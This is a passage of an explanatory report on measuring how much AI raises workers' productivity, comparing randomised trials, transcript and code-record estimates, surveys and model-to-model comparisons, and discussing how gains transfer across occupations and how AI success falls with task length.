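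METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers, and that AI was helping them more by early 2026 than a year before. The new data are only weak evidence of how much more. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have made some developers less willing to work without AI. From its interviews, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

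METR released the data, so others could look for signs of what was missing. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the estimate to roughly 20%. TFD offers this as a rough exercise, not a best guess. It does not account for missing tasks far outside the observed range, such as a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

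Each obvious remedy has a drawback. METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody had a reason to withhold particular tasks. But a developer who relies on AI would then risk losing it for the whole trial, and even more might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay would help, but they would cost more as the work people do with AI gets longer. METR could also choose the tasks itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that this is still possible. Five researchers reproduced results from 20 scientific papers, and finished faster when they worked with an AI agent. But all five co-authored the study, and they picked papers with clear criteria for success and short computing times.

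Trials that compare work with and without AI are still practical outside software. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial in which 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland did a document task and a data analysis task. Ghent University registered another trial, *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work* (2026), in June.

This makes occupations harder to compare, because people are most likely to refuse to work without AI in the occupations where it helps most. If programmers keep the tasks where AI helps most out of a trial and central bank staff do not, trials will understate the programmers' gain and make the two occupations' gains look more alike than they are.

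### Estimating from work records

Studies of work records don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the problem of refusal. Researchers estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. The main example is METR's study of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, which estimated a gain of 1.5x to 13x as a soft upper bound.

METR estimated the time without AI by having one language model summarise each session and a second estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for the parts that succeeded. METR told the second model to ignore failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents. It measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message.

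Both the estimated time without AI and the measured time with it can be wrong. METR checked the model's estimates of the former against 34 human ones, and they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too long. The model tends to count a task as successful if the user closed the session without complaint. It processes each session separately, so it may count work that a later session undid. Its estimates are also for a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do what they specialise in and would be faster. The measured time with AI leaves out time spent not typing, such as half an hour reading the agent's code. When METR asked several staff members for their own estimates on a few days, all were below the figure from the transcripts.

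The staff member with the highest estimated gain ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that gives people one task at a time would not measure any gain from running agents in parallel. However, some of the extra tasks may be low-value work that people would not have done without AI.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to finished code, which has the advantage of being public. It took the pull requests that 41 core contributors had merged into the Codex repository and asked three language models to estimate how long each one would have taken an engineer without AI. It then added up the hours for each contributor on each day. The share of these daily totals that exceeded 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

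The trend is more trustworthy than the level. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were twice too high, the days with 24 hours of work would contain only 12, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. The starting share is also uncertain, since 2% of the 101 days in that first quarter is only two days. The share was about 1% for the rest of 2025 and jumped to 5% in early 2026, so a rise in output during 2026 seems fairly clear. AI's contribution to that rise is less clear, because Epoch had no comparable group of engineers working without AI.

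These methods suit programming because programmers leave detailed records. A lawyer's transcript might contain a draft clause, but not the phone call that prompted it or the negotiation that removed it. Anyone who tries these methods on legal work would first have to check the model's time estimates against lawyers' estimates, as METR did with engineers.

### Asking the workers

Researchers can survey any occupation at low cost and ask workers directly about the value of their work. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

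Several signs suggest that such answers are too high. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. It found public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. The staff may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

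The sample is also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to reply. METR asked the main question in several ways to catch inconsistent answers, and found some. This checks how carefully people answered, but consistent answers can still be wrong about how much AI helped.

The early-2025 trial offers a rough guide to how much to discount a survey answer. Tasks in the trial took 19% longer with AI, which corresponds to an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, while survey respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3x for that period. Dividing 1.3 by 0.84 gives an exaggeration factor of about 1.5, which would reduce the 2x reported for March 2026 to about 1.3x. This is only an illustration, because the two studies involved different people and nobody knows whether workers have since become better or worse judges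 of AI. For a comparison between occupations, it would matter even more whether lawyers exaggerate by the same factor as programmers, which no study has measured.

METR suggests that researchers could survey managers or staff who study productivity, who may be more detached than the people using the tools. It also suggests giving answers real consequences. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. Respondents would have a reason to think harder if researchers took the tools away from some of them for a month, depending on their answers. Those answers would still reflect what AI is worth to the respondents, which may be less than it is worth to their employer.

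### Comparing one model with the next

If people will not work without AI, researchers can compare those who use the current model with those who use its successor. METR's pilot did this with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 and found a 1.8x speed-up on one research task. Nobody has to give up AI, so participants have much less reason to refuse to take part or to hold back tasks. Researchers can also try to hide which model a participant has, which is impossible when the comparison group has no AI.

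The result is the gain from one generation of models to the next. The total gain from AI is the product of the gains from successive generations. If the first useful model gave 1.2x over no AI, the next 1.3x over the first and the third 1.5x over the second, the total would be 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.3x. Errors multiply as well, so overstating each of the three steps by 10% would overstate the total by a third. The first step still requires a comparison with no AI, which in programming may now have to come from old records of how long people took.

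The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Researchers need tasks that are valuable and easy to grade, and AI companies want the same kind of tasks for training, so a new model may improve more on the test than on the rest of people's work. This bias is probably larger for programmers than for lawyers, because more of a programmer's work can be checked. Tasks also go out of date, because once a model can do a task without help, the comparison no longer measures what the model adds to a person's work.

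### Choosing a method

The best method for an occupation depends on whether its workers are still willing to work without AI, whether their work leaves good records and whether anyone can grade it. Using two methods is worthwhile when their biases are opposite. If a trial underestimated the gain and transcripts overestimated it for the same workers and tasks, the true gain would at least lie between the two estimates.

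| Method | What it measures | Likely direction of bias | Where it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on workers' own tasks, as in METR's developer studies | Effect of allowing AI on the time for tasks that people submit | Too low if people refuse to take part or hold back tasks | Occupations where people will still work without AI |
| Trial on set tasks, as in AISI's pilot | Effect of access to AI on the time and quality of those tasks | Probably too high for the whole job if the tasks are short and self-contained | Most desk jobs, if someone can grade the work |
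| Transcripts, as in METR's staff study | Time saved on tasks that people chose to do with AI | Too high | Mainly programming, and other work done largely inside an AI tool |
| Finished work, as in Epoch AI's Codex study | Hours the same output would have taken without AI | Too high as a measure of time saved; better for trends | Mainly programming, and other work with dated archives |
| Survey | Workers' own opinion of their gain | Probably too high | Any occupation |
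| One model against the next | Extra gain from the newer model | Too high if the tasks resemble the model's training | Any occupation with tasks that someone can grade |

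## Whether a gain in one occupation predicts the gain in another

Suppose a well-run trial finds that AI cuts the time programmers need for their work by 30%. A law firm can't infer from that trial alone whether its lawyers would see a similar gain, because results differ a great deal even among studies of programmers.

### The main trials side by side

In the best-known early trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it.

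*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company that gave its customer support agents a tool that suggests replies during chats. The company introduced the tool in stages rather than through a randomised trial, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who did not.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested management consultants at Boston Consulting Group on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well and on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between these two kinds of work, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it.

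Neither of the two most recent papers studies a single occupation. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments at an online shopping platform, each adding AI to a different part of the business. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked Argentine adults to answer a boss's email by diagnosing a business's problem and proposing a solution.

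| Work | Design | Sample | Model | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writing (Noy and Zhang) | Randomised, online | 453 professionals | GPT-3.5 | 40% less time, 18% higher grades |
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Staged introduction in one firm | 5,172 agents | GPT-3 | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Consulting, within AI's range (Dell’Acqua and colleagues) | Randomised, one firm | 758 consultants in the whole trial | GPT-4 | 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster, higher quality |
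| Consulting, outside AI's range (same trial) | Randomised, one firm | As above | GPT-4 | 19 percentage points fewer correct answers |
| Online retail (Fang and colleagues) | Seven randomised experiments, one firm | Tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products in each | Tools from 2023–24 | Sales between unchanged and 16.3% higher |
| Business problem-solving (Cruces and colleagues) | Randomised, online | 1,174 adults | GPT-4.1 | Scores 0.83 to 1.24 standard deviations higher |

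These figures show how much results vary from one kind of work to another, but they don't measure what AI adds today because all of the models are several generations old.

Only some of the results are in comparable units. Taking 40% less time means working 1.67 times as fast, and resolving 15% more issues per hour means working 1.15 times as fast. The retail figures measure what customers bought, which depends on much more than how fast people worked. The Argentine scores measure quality, and their units depend on how widely participants' scores varied.

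Three programming trials would have given very different predictions of how much time AI saves on legal work. Choi and colleagues gave law students GPT-4 for four drafting tasks, and the students finished about 22% faster, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. In the programming trial by Peng and colleagues, freelancers with an early coding assistant built a small web server about 56% faster. Google's engineers took 21% less time per task, as Imas (2026) reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running list of studies. In METR's first trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. Someone predicting from the Google trial would have been almost exactly right about the law students, but could not have known in advance to choose that trial.

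### How much results vary within programming

To measure this variation, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Some studies timed tasks and others counted code contributions, so they divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies between people or projects.

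The average effect is 0.33 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58, so AI seems to have helped programmers on average. But that interval describes the average across studies, and someone planning a new study or introducing AI at one company needs to know how far a single setting may be from that average. Maier and colleagues estimate the variance between studies at 0.22, after allowing for chance. A setting's true effect therefore typically differs from the average by about 0.47 standard deviations (the square root of 0.22), which is more than the average effect itself.

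The usual formula for the range to expect in a new setting adds this variance to the square of the average's standard error, which is 0.13:

0.33 ± 2.14 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) = 0.33 ± 1.04

The multiplier 2.14 comes from the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of estimates. The range runs from about −0.7 to 1.4. It was calculated from the published figures, and Maier and colleagues do not report it.

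In the writing trial, a saving of 11 minutes was equal to 0.75 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 15 minutes. On a similar task that takes 27 minutes without AI, the range would run from losing ten minutes to saving about 20. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would make programmers less productive in about one new setting in four.

By the same figures, the true effects of two randomly chosen programming studies typically differ by √(2 × 0.22), or 0.66 standard deviations, which is twice the average effect, so one programming study predicts another poorly. A programming trial would be of much use to the law firm only if it predicted lawyers' gains better than it predicts other programmers' gains, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

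The setting of a study accounts for about 36% of the variance in effects. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differs significantly from zero. Knowing the setting could make a prediction for a new laboratory study somewhat more precise, but the remaining standard deviation would still be nearly 0.4. Studies with a lower risk of bias also tended to find smaller effects, 0.08 against 0.50, although that difference could be due to chance.

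Some of the gap between laboratory and company results may come from measuring effects in standard deviations. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time in both places. Times don't vary much in the laboratory, where everyone writes the same small program, but at the company one job takes ten minutes and the next takes a week. Dividing the same saving by a larger standard deviation gives a smaller effect. Researchers often use the logarithm of time because equal percentage changes then have equal size, so a 20% saving is always a drop of 0.22. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.3 in the laboratory and 0.8 at the company, that drop is 0.74 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.28 at the company. Comparisons between occupations should therefore use percentages where possible, because task lengths may vary more in one occupation than in another.

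Results vary just as widely beyond programming. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. Chance explains only about 7% of the variation between the results. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the average therefore implies little about any particular application.

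### Whether novices gain most

A common generalisation from the early trials is that AI helps novices most. If that were reliable, a firm could use its staff's level of experience to help predict its gains.

Several of the larger studies found that AI helped less skilled or less educated people more. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour with AI, while the most skilled gained little speed and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Among the consultants, those who started below average improved by 43% on tasks within AI's capabilities, against 17% for the rest. In Argentina, people with more education outscored people with less by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, so AI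 closed three-quarters of the gap.

In the writing trial, most people who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. This suggests that the weakest writers improved the most because most people submitted much the same text. But the weakest writers gained more only in quality. People with low grades on the first task got better grades on the second, while people with high grades kept theirs. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so Noy and Zhang would have found no advantage for novices if they had measured only time.

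In other settings, stronger users gained more or lost less. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser over WhatsApp. Imas reports that businesses already doing well improved by about 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a trial with Korean students in which ChatGPT lowered mathematics scores, especially for weaker students, who had trouble telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. More experienced engineers at Google also saved more time.

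Both patterns make sense if the gain depends on how the AI compares with the person using it and on whether that person can spot its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance much more when the AI alone was better than the person alone. AI outperforms novices more often than it outperforms experts, so novices gain most on tasks where the AI is reliably good. When the AI is often wrong, users need to spot its mistakes, which experts are usually better at. The consulting trial fits this account, since AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants on tasks within its capabilities but not on tasks beyond them. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that also differed in other ways.

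Skill at using AI may matter more than either experience or education. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam, and the others scored 48%. Students who were better at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers gained significantly more from it, but students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not.

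This trial is weak evidence about work. It measured exam results after private study, and 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. Anand and Idan describe skill at using AI as self-assessed in one place and inferred from behaviour in another, so it is unclear what they measured. Because the exam was about language models, people who are good at using them may also have found the subject easier to learn with ChatGPT. The trial also had so few students that it could easily have missed an effect of prior knowledge. Cruces and colleagues had a much larger sample and found a less dramatic result. People with more education wrote more detailed prompts and used the assistant somewhat better, but they gained less from it because they had needed less help.

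Even where novices gain most, the average gain in an occupation depends on how much of its output they produce. Suppose that in two offices, AI raises output by 30% for novices and not at all for experienced staff. If novices produce half the output in the first office, it gains 15%, roughly as in the customer support study. If they produce a fifth of the output in the second, it gains 6%. A manager who applied the first office's figure to the second would expect two and a half times the actual gain. Trials should therefore report gains by experience, so that others can apply them to their own mix of staff.

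### What else differs between two trials

A trial of programmers and a trial of lawyers may give different results because of the model used as well as the occupation. Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students one of two AI tools for the same six legal tasks, so only the tool varied. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that a specialised legal tool saved 14% to 37% of the time, depending on the task, while OpenAI's o1-preview saved 12% to 28% but improved quality more.

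Maier and colleagues added the programming studies one by one in order of publication and found that the gains did not grow. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains, but their data can't really support that conclusion. Nine of the 16 estimates come from tools built on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Codex, an early coding model, and their list omits the model for five others. Studies also take a long time to appear, so a paper from 2025 may well describe a model from 2022.

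The choice of tasks can even change the direction of the effect. The same model helped the consultants with one kind of work and misled them on the other. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT because the tasks required clear, fairly generic writing and no knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge.

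The gain also depends on what people had before. On the shopping platform, the largest increase in sales, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. Customers without it had no live help. Sales rose by only 2% to 3% where AI wrote product descriptions or refined a search system that already used machine learning. One technical team built all seven applications for the same company, so differences between firms can't explain the variation. Similarly, lawyers who already have good templates may gain less from AI drafting than lawyers without them.

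How an organisation uses the AI can matter as much as the AI itself. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the radiologists became slower and on average no more accurate, even though the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women instead changed the screening procedure, comparing AI-supported mammography with the standard two readings. Imas reports that readings fell by 44% and cancers found rose by 29%. The two trials used different images and software, so procedure may not explain the whole contrast. But using either trial alone to forecast the effect of AI on radiologists would have given the wrong result for the other.

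Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received a short introduction to writing prompts. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that 84.5% of answers to the problem outside AI's range were correct without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. A ten-point gap between two groups that differed only in that introduction would be large, but it could still be due to chance, because each group had only about 125 people on that problem if the researchers divided the consultants evenly.

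Finally, occupations differ in how good the work has to be. Imas describes trials at three companies in which developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more pull requests, while the success rate of their builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by about 5.5 percentage points. A company that tolerates failed builds would record a larger gain than one that doesn't. Suppose AI cuts the time for a first draft from 60 minutes to 30 for both programmers and lawyers. The programmer's tests run automatically, but the lawyer has to spend another 20 minutes checking every citation in the draft. The programmer then saves 50% of the time and the lawyer 17%.

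A fair comparison gives both occupations the same model and the same amount of training, and measures the time until the work meets the profession's standard. Giving both a shared task, such as writing a memo, can then help show why their gains still differ. If lawyers and programmers gain equally on the memo but differently on their own work, the difference probably comes from the tasks. If their gains differ on the memo too, the difference may come from the people, for example from their experience with AI.

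### Predicting an occupation left out of the data

The most direct test of transfer is to predict the gain in an occupation before measuring it.

1. Measure the gain in several occupations in the same way, with the same model.
2. Choose an occupation to leave out, and record features of its tasks that might predict the gain, such as how well AI does them alone or how much background knowledge they need.
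3. Predict the gain in that occupation from the results for the others. Publish the prediction, with a range, before anyone collects the data.
4. Run the trial in the occupation that was left out, and compare the result with the prediction.
5. Repeat the procedure, leaving out a different occupation each time.

A prediction based on task features should be compared with the simplest alternative, the average gain in the other occupations. If that average is always close to the actual gain, effects transfer across occupations, and nobody needs to study task features. If the average predicts poorly but task features predict well, effects transfer only between occupations with similar tasks. If neither predicts better than assuming no gain, a firm has to run its own trial.

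Suppose AI alone can do 50% of analysts' tasks to a professional standard, 60% of programmers' and 70% of marketers', and in trials it saves these workers 25%, 30% and 35% of their time. For lawyers, who are not yet in the data, AI alone can do 30% of the tasks. The average saving in the other three occupations predicts that lawyers will save 30% of their time. In each of those occupations, the percentage of time saved is half the percentage of tasks AI can do, and that pattern predicts 15% for lawyers. If a trial then finds that lawyers save 18%, the prediction from the pattern is off by 3 percentage points and the average is off by 12. The pattern could have been closer by luck, so the test has to be repeated with each of the other occupations left out in turn.

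Two mistakes can make gains seem to transfer more than they do. If researchers choose the features after seeing the results, they can nearly always find some that fit. And if the lawyers' trial uses much the same tasks as the other trials, such as writing short emails, a correct prediction shows only that those tasks are similar across occupations.

The consulting trial came close to such a test. Its designers predicted, from what GPT-4 could and could not do, that it would help with one kind of task and not the other, and they were right. They predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size, but the result suggests that AI's performance on the tasks may predict gains better than the occupation does. It can't predict them fully, because people don't always make good use of what the AI can do. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working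 with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose each person in a trial does one task, and half of them have AI. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of log time and δ is the effect to detect, also in log time. With σ = 0.8 and a 20% saving, δ is 0.22 and n comes to about 200. The trial therefore needs about 400 people.

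To find out whether lawyers save more than programmers, researchers have to estimate both savings and subtract one from the other. The difference depends on four averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large, and each of the four groups needs about 400 people, or about 1,600 in total. This is enough to distinguish a saving of 20% from none, or a saving of 36% from one of 20%, since in both cases one occupation's remaining time is 20% shorter than the other's. Distinguishing 30% from 20% would take about 4,500 people.

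| Comparison | People needed |
|---|---|
| 20% saving against none, one occupation | about 400 |
| 20% saving in one occupation, none in the other | about 1,600 |
| 30% saving in one occupation, 20% in the other | about 4,500 |

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by making task times less variable. In the writing trial, where the tasks were similar in length, the standard deviation of log time was probably about 0.5, judging from the reported minutes. With that much variation, about 650 people would be enough for the comparison that otherwise needs 1,600. Asking people beforehand how long a task will take also helps, as it did in METR's trial. If the forecasts explain half the variation in time, the trial needs half as many people.

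By this standard, even the well-known trials are too small to compare occupations. Noy and Zhang's 453 participants came from six occupations. If the occupations were equally represented, a comparison of any two would include about 150 people. That is enough to distinguish a 40% time saving in one occupation from no saving in the other, but not from a 25% saving. The trial shows that AI helped a mixed group of professionals with writing, but it doesn't show that AI helped marketers as much as managers.

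A large trial of two occupations gives only one comparison. It could show clearly that lawyers gain less than programmers without helping a hospital predict the gain for its administrators. Researchers with 1,600 participants could instead recruit about 130 from each of 12 occupations. Each estimate would be rough. An estimated saving of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from a saving of 39% to a loss of 5%. But the researchers could check 12 predictions instead of one, and see whether features of the tasks predict the gains better than the average gain does.

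## Testing AI alone on work from many occupations

Trials in a dozen occupations are slow and expensive, and some of the workers they need will refuse to give up AI. Evaluators can cover far more occupations by having a model do the work alone and asking someone who knows the occupation to judge the output. This method uses the same model and instructions for every occupation. The judgments might also help predict the gain in an occupation that nobody has studied, since workers probably gain more from AI that can do more of their work unaided.

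*Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, uses the term "automation evaluations" for research that tries to predict how much work AI could take over and how that would affect labour markets. GovAI thinks all existing approaches have major limitations and that researchers can't yet make reliable predictions.

A model's success rate on test tasks doesn't measure how much it would raise a worker's productivity. Test designers usually put everything the model needs into the brief, whereas an employee has to know that one client hates long emails or that a certain spreadsheet is out of date. Most tests also give the model a single attempt and don't let it ask questions, while people at work ask what the boss wants and revise after comments.

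A success rate also leaves out the time it takes to find the failures. Suppose a memo takes an hour by hand, AI drafts it instantly, and checking the draft takes 20 minutes. If 90% of drafts are usable and the worker writes the rest by hand, the average memo takes 20 + 6 = 26 minutes, a saving of 57%. If only 60% are usable, it takes 20 + 24 = 44 minutes, a saving of 27%. But a draft that fails the test may need only a small correction, in which case the success rate understates how much AI helps.

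### Thousands of tasks, rated by people who do them

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the broadest test so far, with more than 60,000 ratings of AI's work on 6,648 tasks from O*NET.

The researchers had GPT-4 narrow the database's 18,786 tasks to the 11,768 where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific briefs of about 150 words. It checked that each brief covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each brief in at most 700 words.

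The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that a brief was realistic and representative, estimated how long the work would take a person, and rated the five answers from 1 to 9 as a manager might. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 to 3 means the work needs substantial or complete redoing, and a score of 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. Work that scores 7 or higher is usable as delivered. A 7 means it is just sufficient, an 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and a 9 means it is better than that.

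In one restaurant task, the till has failed and a waiter has to write three bills for a table of five, with half-price appetisers, one free dish, a gift card and separate taxes on food and alcohol. Two of the bills split a $12 plate of calamari, discounted to $6, so each should include $3. The answer that the rater marked down charged $6 on each.

Across all models and briefs, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Mertens and colleagues also give results for 22 families of occupations, and the table below shows eight of them. The last column shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a dash means the researchers found no clear relationship.

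| Job family | Usable as delivered | Average task length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | – |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | – |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 | −0.15 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
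| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | – |

Law has the lowest success rate of the 22 families, and installation and repair has the highest. The legal figure rests on only 600 ratings, or about 120 briefs, but a gap of 19 points is too large to be due to chance. Some of the gap may come from differences between raters, because workers in each occupation judged the answers by their own standards, and lawyers may expect more than mechanics do from a "just sufficient" answer.

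The ranking is also a poor guide to which jobs AI could change most, because it covers only the tasks in each job that AI can attempt in writing. If such tasks filled 80% of a lawyer's week and 10% of a mechanic's, then at the success rates in the table, AI alone could do about 40% of the lawyer's work and 7% of the mechanic's.

Computer work ranks near the bottom, which is surprising because AI is supposed to be strongest there. Its tasks were longer than most, and length affects results in that family. The format probably does too, because a coding agent normally runs its program, reads the error messages and tries again, while the models here could only write an answer of up to 700 words. The study therefore can't show whether AI is further ahead in programming than in other fields.

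### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how AI's abilities spread across tasks of different lengths. They fitted a logistic curve, which keeps the predicted probability of success between 0 and 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ T))

Here T is the time in minutes that a person would need for the task, and a + b log₁₀ T is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The slope, b, is the change in the log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. For all models together, a is 1.02 and b is −0.27.

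A slope of −0.27 is shallow. For comparison, the table also shows a curve with the same success rate at 100 minutes but a slope of −1.08, the slope Mertens and colleagues get from METR's data on software and research tasks.

| Time for a person | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 35% |
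| 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) | 48% | 16% |

Suppose a new model is as reliable on any task as its predecessor was on a task a tenth as long. On the steep curve, its success on 17-hour tasks rises from 35% to 62%. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave, because workers would see AI go quickly from mostly failing at a kind of task to mostly succeeding. On the shallow curve, success on the same tasks rises only from 55% to 62%. This pattern is a rising tide, in which performance improves on short and long tasks alike.

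Mertens and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in success as tasks got longer in about half of the job families, but it was never steep. They detected no decline in the other half. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that doing well on long tasks may require extra training in how to combine the steps.

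They also offer a theory of what determines the slope. Suppose a task requires a chain of critical steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. The faster the number of these steps grows with the length of the task, the steeper the curve. A program with one wrong line may not run, whereas a long training plan with one weak paragraph is still usable. That would explain why METR's tasks, which mostly have definite answers, produce a steeper curve than office work does.

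### A fast doubling time from a modest gain

Mertens and colleagues report two measures of progress for the best models of each period that seem to conflict. The length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which would be among the fastest rates anyone has measured. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, depending on task length.

Both figures come from the same curve. Among these leading models, the slope is −0.31 and the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year. In the second quarter of 2024, the models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, a log-odds of 0.41. Fifteen months later, the log-odds had risen by about 0.51, to 0.92, a success rate of just over 70%.

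Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.31 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.093. A year's progress raises them by 0.41, which offsets 4.4 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Over the 15 months, the length of task that AI could complete 60% of the time therefore grew from an hour and a half to about 70 hours.

To halve the failure rate from 40% to 20%, the log-odds of success have to rise from 0.41 to 1.39. At an increase of 0.41 a year, that takes 2.4 years.

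The doubling time is short mainly because the curve is shallow. AI was already almost as good at 70-hour tasks as at 90-minute ones, so a small improvement was enough to bring the longer tasks up to 60%. If the curve were perfectly flat, AI would pass 60% at every task length at once, and the doubling time would be zero.

Comparisons between fields can therefore be very misleading. In the following table, only the slope differs between rows. The log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year in every row, so AI improves equally fast on any two tasks that start from the same success rate.

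| Slope | Where it comes from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −1.08 | METR's software and research tasks | 9.5 months |
| −0.29 | Computer and mathematical occupations | 2.5 months |
| −0.14 | Office and administrative support | 1.2 months |

Doubling times alone can mislead about how fast AI is improving, because the gain in success rate also depends on the slope. Judged only by doubling times, AI would appear to be improving twice as fast at office work as at computer work, and nearly eight times as fast as on METR's tasks. Fields with the same doubling time can also improve at different rates. If task length doubled every 2.7 months, success on a task would rise from 60% to 86% in one year in a field with a slope of −1.08, but only from 60% to 69% with the MIT slope.

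For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. Researchers who want to compare fields could report success rates at a few fixed task lengths, such as one hour and one day, along with the slope.

### The projection for 2030

If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate, leading models will succeed at most of the tasks in the data 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. The success rate would be 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work that is better. Near-perfect success at average quality would come around 2035.

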